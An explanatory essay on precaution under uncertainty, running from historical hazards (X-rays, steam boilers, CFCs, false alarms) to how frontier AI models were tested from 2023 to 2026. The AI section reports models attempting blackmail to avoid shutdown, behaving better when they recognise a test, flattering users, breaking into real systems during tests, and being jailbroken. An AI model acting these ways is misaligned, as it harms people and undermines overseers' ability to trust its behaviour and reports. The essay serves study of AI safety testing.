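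### Early control and late knowledge

The best-known statement of the problem is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology-policy scholar David Collingridge. People can change a new technology cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Latency makes this much worse. Suppose that use of a technology doubles every *d* years and that its harm takes *L* years to appear. By the time the first users fall ill, use has grown by a factor of

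2^(*L*/*d*)

For fatal skin cancers among X-ray workers, the latency *L* was about 30 years. If use of a technology with that latency doubled every five years, it would grow by a factor of 2⁶, or 64, between the first victims' initial exposure and their deaths. If the harm were a burn that appeared in three weeks, use would hardly have changed by the time it appeared.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct, to keep alternatives available, and to go on looking for errors after they decide. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

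The historical cases support only part of his argument. Late control was expensive for CFCs in refrigerators, which needed a new gas, but fairly cheap for X-rays, because clinics could add lead to machines they already owned. The cost of late control depends largely on whether a precaution can be added to the existing technology or requires replacing it.

People also knew more early on than the dilemma implies. The European Environment Agency found that in many of its cases adequate information existed long before regulators acted, but it did not reach them or they discounted it. Doctors knew by 1897 that benzene poisons bone marrow, and in 1899 they described the first cases of a skin disease caused by PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. Serious restrictions on benzene and PCBs came only in the 1960s and 1970s.

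### Trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that precaution can make people less safe. He thought cautious regulators were demanding "trial without error", a rule that nobody may try a thing until somebody has shown it will do no harm. But people mostly learn what is safe by trying things, so the rule also deprives them of the knowledge they need.

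Wildavsky used jogging as an example. A person is more likely to have a heart attack while running than while sitting still, but people who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks overall. A regulator who looked only at the danger of each run would forbid running, and more people would die. Wildavsky also argued that richer societies are safer, so rules that slow economic growth may cause deaths that nobody counts.

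He accepted precaution against dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent. For other dangers, he recommended *resilience*, the ability to recover from harm that nobody foresaw. A resilient society has spare resources, general knowledge and more than one way of doing things.

Modern anesthesia is good evidence for Wildavsky's argument for trial and error. A loose breathing hose causes trouble within minutes, and the people in the room can usually find it and often reconnect it in time. X-ray workers had no such chance to correct their mistakes, because their cancers appeared years after exposure. There was only one ozone layer to experiment on, and nobody could replace it.

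Collingridge advised people to prefer experiments they can recover from, which covers this gap better than Wildavsky's advice. The two sides disagree less about resilience than their dispute suggests, since the European agency, which favored precaution, also wanted diverse technologies.

### Separating the estimate from the decision

Arguments about precaution often mix up how dangerous something is with how much danger people should accept. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council tried to separate the two in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. It used *risk assessment* for estimating harm and *risk management* for deciding what to do about it, and divided an assessment into four steps:

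1. Hazard identification: can this substance cause this harm at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the harm change with the dose?
3. Exposure assessment: who receives how much?
4. Risk characterization: how much harm should people expect, and how sure is the estimate?

Officials then weigh the answer against costs, laws and public opinion. The committee did not want a separate agency for each job. It also acknowledged that scientists have to choose assumptions that the evidence cannot settle, such as whether to extend a dose-response line straight down to zero, and it wanted agencies to write guidelines for those choices.

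The radium limit of 1941 shows why it is useful to separate the assessment of a hazard from the decision about how careful to be. The committee that set the limit estimated the lowest harmful amount and then divided it by ten, so later researchers could correct the estimate and check whether the margin was still large enough. The German X-ray rules of 1913 gave only a thickness of lead, chosen partly so that doctors could still work. A reader could not tell how much of that figure came from evidence and how much from convenience.

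The four steps offer little help against ignorance, because the first starts with a harm somebody already has in mind. An investigator in 1930 could have applied all four steps to poisoning by CFC-12 and correctly found the risk negligible. The European agency argued that the public should help decide, before an assessment begins, which questions scientists ask. That might add to the list of suspected harms, but in 1930 no member of the public suspected harm to the ozone layer either.

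### Exploding boilers

By the early 1990s, engineers were using software to control dangerous machines. In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1992), the computer scientist Nancy Leveson found a precedent in the boilers of early steam engines. Product safety engineers reprinted the comparison in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* in 2021.

James Watt's engines ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because he expected boilers to burst. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and economical, and boilers did burst. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

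Engineers added valves to release steam at a dangerous pressure and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson says this was because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler and wrongly assumed that careful people would operate it. Operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. After an explosion, people usually blamed the operator or owner and rarely the designer.

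From 1831 to 1836, a team from the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to investigate why boilers exploded, and even blew some up in a quarry. One popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. The team proved that the water did not split. Others believed that water injected into very hot steam flashed into vapor and burst the boiler, but the team found that the more water it injected, the further the pressure fell. It also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

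In Leveson's account, Congress corrected the problem on steamboats with a law in 1852, but the law did not cover locomotives or factories. Britain was slow too. *State and the Steamboiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes a witness who told Parliament in 1870 that factory boilers went "without any inspection whatever". Britain enforced high standards later in the century, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there, compared with 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice as many people, so its death rate per person was about fourteen times as high, though a comparison per boiler would be fairer.

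In 2004 Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, drew a stronger conclusion: safety devices failed, and accident rates fell rapidly only after engineers understood how boilers generate steam. The record from American rivers does not fit this well. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, combined counts of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew traveled. Their yearly figures give these totals and averages:

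| Years | Explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1832 | 31 | 32 |
| 1833–1840 | 73 | 18 |
| 1841–1848 | 85 | 10 |
| 1849–1852 | 52 | 7 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 2 |

The risk of an explosion per mile had already fallen by more than three-quarters before the 1852 law, because traffic was growing much faster than the number of explosions. That number was still rising, and a writer in Scientific American recalled that disasters were "constantly on the increase" in those years.

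Much of the early improvement came from mechanics who had no good theory of explosions. Boilers usually burst at or near a dock. The pump that fed them ran off the engine's main shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, and the water could fall low enough to expose metal to the fire. People on the rivers knew that low water and explosions went together, though they did not know this explanation. In the years before 1852, many boats got a separate pump that kept working at the dock. The Franklin Institute's findings reached few of these people at first. Besides publishing the findings in its journal, the institute printed only 500 copies, and the government did not distribute a long summary until 1849.

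The two federal laws had very different results. The 1838 law required inspections twice a year but did not say what inspectors should check, and the boat's owner paid the inspector $5 a visit. Langlois and colleagues found that it had no measurable effect. Under the 1852 law, the government paid the inspectors, who had to test every boiler once a year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler is likely to leak or split under this test instead of exploding. The law also required a safety valve in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it. Using their model, the researchers estimate that there would have been about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860 if earlier trends had continued, instead of 47.

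Better pumps and wider knowledge arrived at almost the same time as the law, so the law may not explain all of the improvement. But when the researchers moved the assumed date of the change back to 1848 or 1850, they no longer found a significant effect, which makes earlier improvements a less likely explanation. Inspectors could use the pressure test without a theory of explosions, because they only had to know that a boiler that held at 150 pounds would probably hold at 100.

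Leveson also compared how inventors responded to danger. Watt campaigned against high-pressure steam, and Thomas Edison against high-voltage electricity, but neither could stop the technology. Elihu Thomson, who later burned his own finger to test X-rays, also thought high voltage too dangerous, but he designed safety devices for it and argued that they would help a company compete. Leveson thought Thomson's approach the most practical, and the steamboat case supports that view, because people kept the high-pressure engine and made its boiler safer.

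### Three warnings from the European reports

The European Environment Agency published two collections of case studies, in 2001 and 2013. According to the agency's *Introduction* (2013), the first examined whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. It ended with twelve lessons, many of which concern how governments should work, such as by keeping regulators independent of industry. Three points from the 2001 volume are more useful to someone facing an unfamiliar hazard.

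The first rule is that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety when nobody has looked. British officials thought cattle had probably caught BSE from sheep with a similar disease, but experiments to test whether cattle could catch the sheep disease did not begin until 1996, ten years after BSE appeared. Asbestos workers made the same mistake when they pointed to the healthy pensioners at their firm's Christmas party as evidence of safety, because the people asbestos had killed were not there.

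A search that finds nothing is worth as much as its chance of finding something. Suppose that a harm, if it exists, has a probability *w* of showing up in a search, and that the search never reports a harm that isn't there. Then

odds of harm after a clean search = odds before × (1 − *w*)

If a search with a 90% chance of detecting the harm finds nothing, the odds that the harm exists fall to a tenth of what they were. If nobody has looked, *w* is zero and the odds don't change. The agency warned that *w* is close to zero for some expensive monitoring. Research ships, for example, may collect too few samples for anyone to distinguish a harmful change from ordinary variation.

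Second, persistence and wide spread are warning signs in themselves. People knew from the start that CFCs, PCBs and MTBE would last a long time and travel far. MTBE, a gasoline additive that replaced lead, went on to give groundwater a bad taste and smell. Chemists can measure how long a substance lasts before anyone suspects it is harmful, and Swedish chemicals policy uses persistence and buildup in living things as stand-ins for unknown harm.

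Persistence affects how long any harm from a substance would last, but it does not show that the substance is harmful. The agency's cases were all known hazards, so they cannot be used to estimate how many persistent substances do no damage. The rule would also have missed chloroform, which leaves the body quickly. Persistence is a better reason to delay the mass release of a substance than to ban it.

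Third, short-term harm came before long-term harm with sulfur dioxide, radiation, benzene, asbestos, PCBs and TBT, a chemical in ships' paint, but there was no such warning with BSE or CFCs. The agency therefore treated short-term harm as a reason to suspect long-term harm, but did not treat its absence as reassurance. Makers of CFCs and early X-ray specialists had both relied on the absence of short-term harm as reassurance.

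The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, from the 2013 volume, adds that the known harms of a hazard tend to grow over time. Researchers linked asbestos to lung scarring early in the twentieth century, to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, another cancer, around 1960. They also found harm from asbestos, lead and radiation at lower and lower doses. But some fears have shrunk, such as the fear of inherited radiation damage. A collection of disasters will also tend to overrepresent hazards whose known harms grew.

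### The case against precaution

Precaution also has drawbacks. The European Environment Agency's 2001 *Conclusions* mentions lost innovations and abandoned research. Critics argue that regulators delay benefits, act on false alarms and push people toward harmful substitutes.

British electrical rules of the 1890s were an early example of safety rules delaying a technology. According to Leveson, critics blamed strict insulation standards for raising costs and slowing the spread of electricity, while many British engineers replied that the rules prevented fires and injuries. Food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs and insects, is a clearer case. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after studies found adverse effects in animals fed irradiated food, and approved no more foods until the 1980s. International reviews then found irradiated food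 safe. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry could save up to $50 million a year.

Banning one hazard can also bring back another. Nitrites in cured meat can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning. In the late 1970s American officials considered a ban, but instead reduced the permitted amount and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after an inspection program began, almost all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the cancer-causing chemicals. Officials were able to reduce one danger without reviving the other only because they understood both.

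The false alarm that did people the most harm began in January 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the program because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. It had struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. At that rate, 200 to 400 vaccinated people would have developed the disease.

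One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, the kind of reversible choice Collingridge recommended. The official in charge believed that distribution would then take too long. This was a serious concern, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the flu vaccine had reached patients before the main outbreaks. But the committee never openly discussed the idea.

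The European agency's main answer to the critics is that people can cancel a mistaken precaution, but cannot cancel irreversible harm. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* whether or not the warning is right, and that it prevents harm worth *H* if the warning is right. If the chance that it is right is *p*, acting pays on average when

*p* > *C*/*H*

If the harm would be twenty times the cost of the precaution, a 5% chance of harm is enough to justify acting. Being able to cancel the precaution early lowers its cost, *C*, and irreversible damage raises the harm, *H*. Under a 1973 Swedish law that applied similar reasoning, regulators could restrict a chemical on scientific suspicion of a risk, while a manufacturer had to show beyond reasonable doubt that it was safe.

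The argument works well for restrictions that a government can lift, such as a ban on CFC hairspray. It is much weaker when the precaution is itself a medical treatment, because nobody can take back an injection. Also, nobody can reliably estimate *p* or *H* under ignorance.

### Counting the false alarms

The editors of the 2001 volume looked for false alarms but found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. They suggested candidates for later study, including the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. Such cases are hard to classify because a real hazard can look like a false alarm if programmers fix the dangerous faults in time.

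Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched more systematically in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk did not exist.

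Only four cases passed. In 2013 Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, explained how they had classified the rest:

- About a third were real risks.
- In about another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed.
- Some were alarms on which no government had acted.
- Some critics had defined the risk too narrowly, for example by ignoring harm to the environment.
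- In others, reducing one risk would have increased another.

The four cases were swine flu, food irradiation, saccharin and a corn disease. In 1977 regulators required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists now generally think the process that caused it does not matter in people. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a blight to destroy much of the harvest, but the blight did far less damage than it had the year before.

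The 88 cases were accusations, many of them from a few critical books, including one by Wildavsky. Nobody counted all the precautions that governments had taken, so four false alarms out of 88 does not mean that only 5% of precautions are mistaken. About a third of the cases are also still disputed, and if every one of those risks turned out not to exist, there would be more than 30 false alarms instead of four.

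The definition also leaves out some serious mistakes. In 1998 a small study suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Large studies found no link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine. The case did not count because no government restricted the vaccine. It was still a false alarm in the ordinary sense, since the parents took a precaution against a harm that did not exist.

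In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) also objected to the "real" category. He argued that Hansen and colleagues had sometimes treated worst-case assumptions as facts, or an uncertain statistical link as proof of a cause, which could make a nonexistent risk look real. Acid rain shows a different problem with the category. Wildavsky and others had argued that it posed little or no threat to American forests. A federal program found that it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests but that most forests were not known to be affected. The risk was real, but anyone who feared for forests in general had exaggerated it.

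The study shows that many famous "false alarms" were not clearly false, but it cannot show that false alarms are rare. The choice of precaution therefore depends more on the kind of hazard than on any general rate of error.

### The precautions compared

The table gives a success and a failure for each of the main precautions. The last column shows which question about the hazard best explains the difference: how soon harm appears, whether people can trace it, measure exposure or undo the harm, or who bears it.

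| Precaution | Where it worked | Where it failed | What explains the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce exposure | X-rays: shorter exposures and narrower beams | Chloroform: light, interrupted doses could stop the heart | None of the five |
| Enclose the source | X-rays: lead around the tube | PCBs: "closed" electrical equipment leaked | Undoing it: X-rays stop with the current, but leaked PCBs remain |
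| Raise the dose slowly while watching | Chloroform: avoiding an overdose | X-rays: treating until the skin reddened | Speed: redness came after the damage |
| Test on animals | X-rays: shielded guinea pigs ruled out static electricity | CFCs: healthy animals revealed nothing about ozone | Who bears it: the harm did not fall on whoever breathed the gas |
| Test on oneself | X-rays: Thomson's finger | X-rays: operators who checked tubes with a hand | Speed: Thomson waited for the result, while operators repeated the test for years |
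| Set a limit below known injury | Radium: a tenth of the lowest amount thought harmful | X-rays: a limit based on workers who still looked healthy | Speed and measurement: radium injuries had appeared, and radium stayed in the body |
| Trust inertness | CFCs: no poisoning or fire in the kitchen | CFCs: damage to the ozone layer | Undoing it: an inert gas lasts long enough to reach the stratosphere |
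| Record near misses | Modern anesthesia: loose hoses and swapped syringes | Halothane: liver failure after surgery | Tracing it: staff could see a loose hose but not the cause of a later illness |
| Monitor for the unexpected | Ozone: the long British record in Antarctica | Ozone: satellite warnings that nobody examined for months | None of the five |
| Bring in outside inspectors | Steamboats after 1852 | Steamboats after 1838 | Who bears it: owners paid the first inspectors, while passengers and crew faced the danger |

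Reducing exposure helped with X-rays but could be deadly with chloroform, and none of the five questions explains why. They leave out whether less exposure always means less harm. People can test this without knowing the mechanism by comparing small doses with moderate ones, but the Hyderabad commissions hardly made this comparison.

The satellite monitoring failed for a more ordinary reason. An instrument can record a harm nobody expects, but someone still needs time to investigate strange results and a reliable way to check them.

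How soon the harm appears explains more of these differences than any of the other four questions, and it largely determines when Wildavsky's trial and error is reasonable. It is also the hardest of the five to answer in advance, as the X-ray cancers showed.

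## How frontier AI models are tested, 2023–2026

Midgley tested whether CFC-12 was toxic or flammable because earlier refrigerants had poisoned and burned people. Developers of frontier AI models have much less experience to draw on. Some of the harms they fear most, such as an epidemic started with an AI model's help, have never happened. No theory yet predicts from how a model is trained what it will be able to do or how it will tend to behave.

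A language model is a large mathematical function that takes some text and assigns a probability to every *token*, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. In *pretraining*, a computer program adjusts billions of numbers inside the function until the function predicts a vast collection of text well. In *reinforcement learning*, the second stage, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software, and the program adjusts the numbers to make successful attempts more common. The ability to find security flaws emerges during this process without anyone programming it in, and developers discover it by testing.

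Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a small nonprofit later named METR tested whether the model could copy itself and gather money and computing power on its own, and found that it could not. That September, Anthropic published a *safety framework*, a set of rules that a developer writes for itself to tie test results to safeguards or pauses. OpenAI published its own in December. During the same months, the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute.

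### What developers can predict

Developers can predict a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as they spend more computing power on pretraining, roughly as

loss = *L*₀ + *a* ÷ *C*ᵇ

where *C* is the computing power and the other letters are constants that developers estimate from small models. They can then forecast the loss of a much larger model before paying for it. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) showed that even the path of the loss during training is predictable. With the right recipe for choosing settings, the curves for models of different sizes fall on top of one another after a simple rescaling, so a developer can notice early that a large training run is going wrong.

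A model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, and its link to any particular skill is often irregular. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Developers can measure loss, but they have no curve relating it to specific abilities.

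The effects of reinforcement learning are even harder to predict. In December 2026, researchers at several organizations, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposed a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls the existing debate on this question mostly qualitative. Measuring those pressures could help developers find the cause of an unwanted trait, but they would first have to know which trait to look for.

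Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a model writing a couplet had selected a rhyming word before it began the second line. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tested. The method explains one answer at a time, after the model has given it, so it cannot yet replace testing for finding out how a model might respond to a request nobody has made.

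### From a feared harm to a decision

A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something dangerous, so it starts with choosing a harm to test for. Safety frameworks concentrate on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up its own development. For each harm, the developer describes a level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, OpenAI labels a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

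The next step is to build a task that simulates the harm. The AI Security Institute uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model must break into. Its hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the builders had planted a weak route. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no planted route, so the models had to find one the designers did not know about.

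Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a process they call *elicitation*. They give it suitable tools, plenty of time and repeated attempts. They usually switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, because a criminal might find a way around them. The institute switched them off here, so its results do not describe the public version.

Scoring was simple in this case, since a model either took over the network or did not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported these results:

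| OpenAI model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute said both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

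Twelve successes in twelve runs put the success rate on this network at 78% or more, with 95% confidence, by the formula behind the rule of three. Failures are weaker evidence, because a model that failed twelve times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 22%, and a patient attacker needs to succeed only once. The institute accepted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

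The test may also have overstated the models' abilities, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network had automatic defenses but no security staff watching it, so the test cannot show whether the models would have escaped notice. The network was also smaller than most company networks, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search.

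Comparing such a result with a threshold takes judgment. The institute thought the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating, because the models had attacked a hardened target when given only a general goal. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Both findings may be correct, since "hardened" has no agreed meaning and a network without defenders is easier to attack than one with them.

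Finally, the rating determines what the developer must do. Under OpenAI's rules, a model rated "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on help with hacking, and gave only security professionals it had approved access to a version that refuses fewer requests.

Developers have to test the safeguards too. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used known tricks for getting around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, at least one would get through with probability

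1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

The figure for the older model is over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts suspicious ones. But even a refusal rate above 90% offers limited protection if nobody stops an attacker from trying repeatedly.

### Testing whether AI helps a beginner

In biology, developers mainly worry that a model will help a person do something they could not do alone. To measure that, researchers need a comparison group. Hong and colleagues ran the largest such test in a real laboratory and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

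The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without, or about four people and five. The trial therefore had the same weakness as the Danish study of oximeters, because the event it was designed to count hardly ever happened. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% without AI, a difference that chance could just about explain. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it cannot rule out a modest benefit, or one that only people with some training would get.

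The study also shows how long the best evidence takes to produce. The participants worked in the laboratory in the summer of 2025, and by the time the results came out, developers had replaced the models the participants used.

Written tests are faster than hands-on ones and can give different results. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups of people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, according to the model's system card, the document of test results that developers publish with a new model. Written plans do not test the hands-on steps that most of Hong's participants failed to complete. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, though it did not claim that the model definitely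 had.

Anthropic's later frameworks set a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

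The decisive experiment for the higher threshold would mean trying to create a new weapon, so nobody can run it and Anthropic has to base its judgment on substitutes. Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out partly compensates for this. OpenAI did the same in August 2026, when it could not rule out the "Critical" level after preliminary tests of the unreleased Astra. Doubt counts against the product, as it did under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law, but the developer decides when doubt remains, a decision the Swedish law gave to regulators.

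### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model may be able to do something harmful but rarely do it unless asked. Developers test a model's inclination to misbehave by putting it in a situation where misbehavior would be possible or useful and watching what it does. OpenAI required this kind of test before its own staff could use Astra, and a bad result could block that use.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave models control of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The result shows that training had not removed this behavior, but it does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options.

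Testing a model's abilities requires its best effort, while testing its inclinations requires its normal behavior, which may change if the model recognizes the test. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. Lynch and colleagues ran another version of their blackmail experiment in which Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. What a model writes about its situation may not drive its behavior, but the difference between the two rates is very large.

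Models are quite good at telling tests from real use. Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model would have correctly identified which was the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

An AI model can do well on a safety test because it is safe or because it recognizes the test. Earlier hazards did not pose this problem, because recognizing an experiment could not have kept a guinea pig healthy while it breathed CFC-12. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute replayed a scenario in which an older Claude model had attacked a software project during a test. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. The attack rate alone cannot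 show whether they had become better behaved or better at spotting tests.

One remedy is to make tests more like real work, and another is to interfere with the model's ability to recognize a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that seemed to represent the idea of a fake scenario, and some kinds of misbehavior became more common. This is one of the more useful applications of interpretability to testing so far, although the researchers could not be sure that they had found every such pattern or that they had changed nothing else.

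### How much effort is enough?

The accuracy of an ability test depends on how well testers elicit the ability. A model's score usually rises as testers let it use more tokens to work through a problem, so a single number can mislead. OpenAI now reports some results as a curve instead. *Work smart more than hard, to expand the pareto frontier* uses the results of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on a virology troubleshooting test as an example. Testers have to stop spending at some point, but a well-funded attacker might continue.

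Developers can also test a model by training it to be as dangerous as possible. In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone could download and modify, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to learn what a determined misuser could turn it into. The modified copy still performed below o3, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. This was some reassurance, but only about the training methods OpenAI knew that summer.

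The model being tested can also change. The AI Security Institute tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, an earlier 32-step range. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and the earlier version in three of ten. With so few runs, an improvement at least this large would occur by chance nearly one time in five if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version also solved a range imitating an industrial control system, which no earlier model had solved, in three of ten attempts, so some of the improvement was probably real.

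### Tests that every model passes

A test that every model passes cannot measure further improvement. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether models can exploit software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new flaws may have been harder, or some of the old ones may have been in the model's training data. Either way, the original version was no longer useful for comparing strong models.

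New tests can become too easy just as fast. The Last Ones was still difficult in April 2026, but both Astra models solved a harder range, Zero Energy, the first time the institute used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive. The institute called the result a floor on the models' abilities, because a range they always solve cannot show how much more they could do. The institute also cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so nobody can use the two results to calculate how fast ability is growing.

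The evidence still supports the rough conclusion that, in about seven months, the best models went from occasionally beating a weakly defended network with a planted route to always beating a better-defended one without a planted route. The AI Security Institute called this a rapid advance when it announced the results, and the setup error does not seem large enough to account for it.

### Four days in November

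The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published the model's system card on November 17. At GPT-6 Astra's median time of 42.6 hours, four days would allow only two attempts in a row, so testers have to run attempts in parallel. Parallel runs produce more data, but testers still lack the time to study an odd result, repair the test and start again. The institute intends to separate breaking into the network from moving around inside it in the next version of the range, but that version will come too late to inform the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

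The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to evaluate its models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. Developers reply that automated tests have replaced much of the manual work. That is true of tests somebody has already written, but automation helps much less when a person is exploring a model for something unexpected.

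In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

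Here the harm was visible at once and the developer could undo the change, so the lack of a test did relatively little damage. The same tests would have missed a harm that took years to appear or that people could not trace to a model. The tests may also create harms that nobody was measuring. In 2026, several models broke into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability.

### Is there a unit of capability?

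Radiologists could set common limits more easily once they had the roentgen, a unit of radiation that did not depend on how a person's skin reacted. AI developers have no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous a model is. Governments have used the amount of computation in training as a substitute, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI set its threshold at 10²⁶ mathematical operations. But better methods let developers train more capable models with less computation. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some of the most advanced, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

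The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best scores rose by about 6 points a year before the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by about 14 points a year afterward. The index is useful for following trends, but it has the same weaknesses as the tests it combines, including some on which strong models already score near the maximum.

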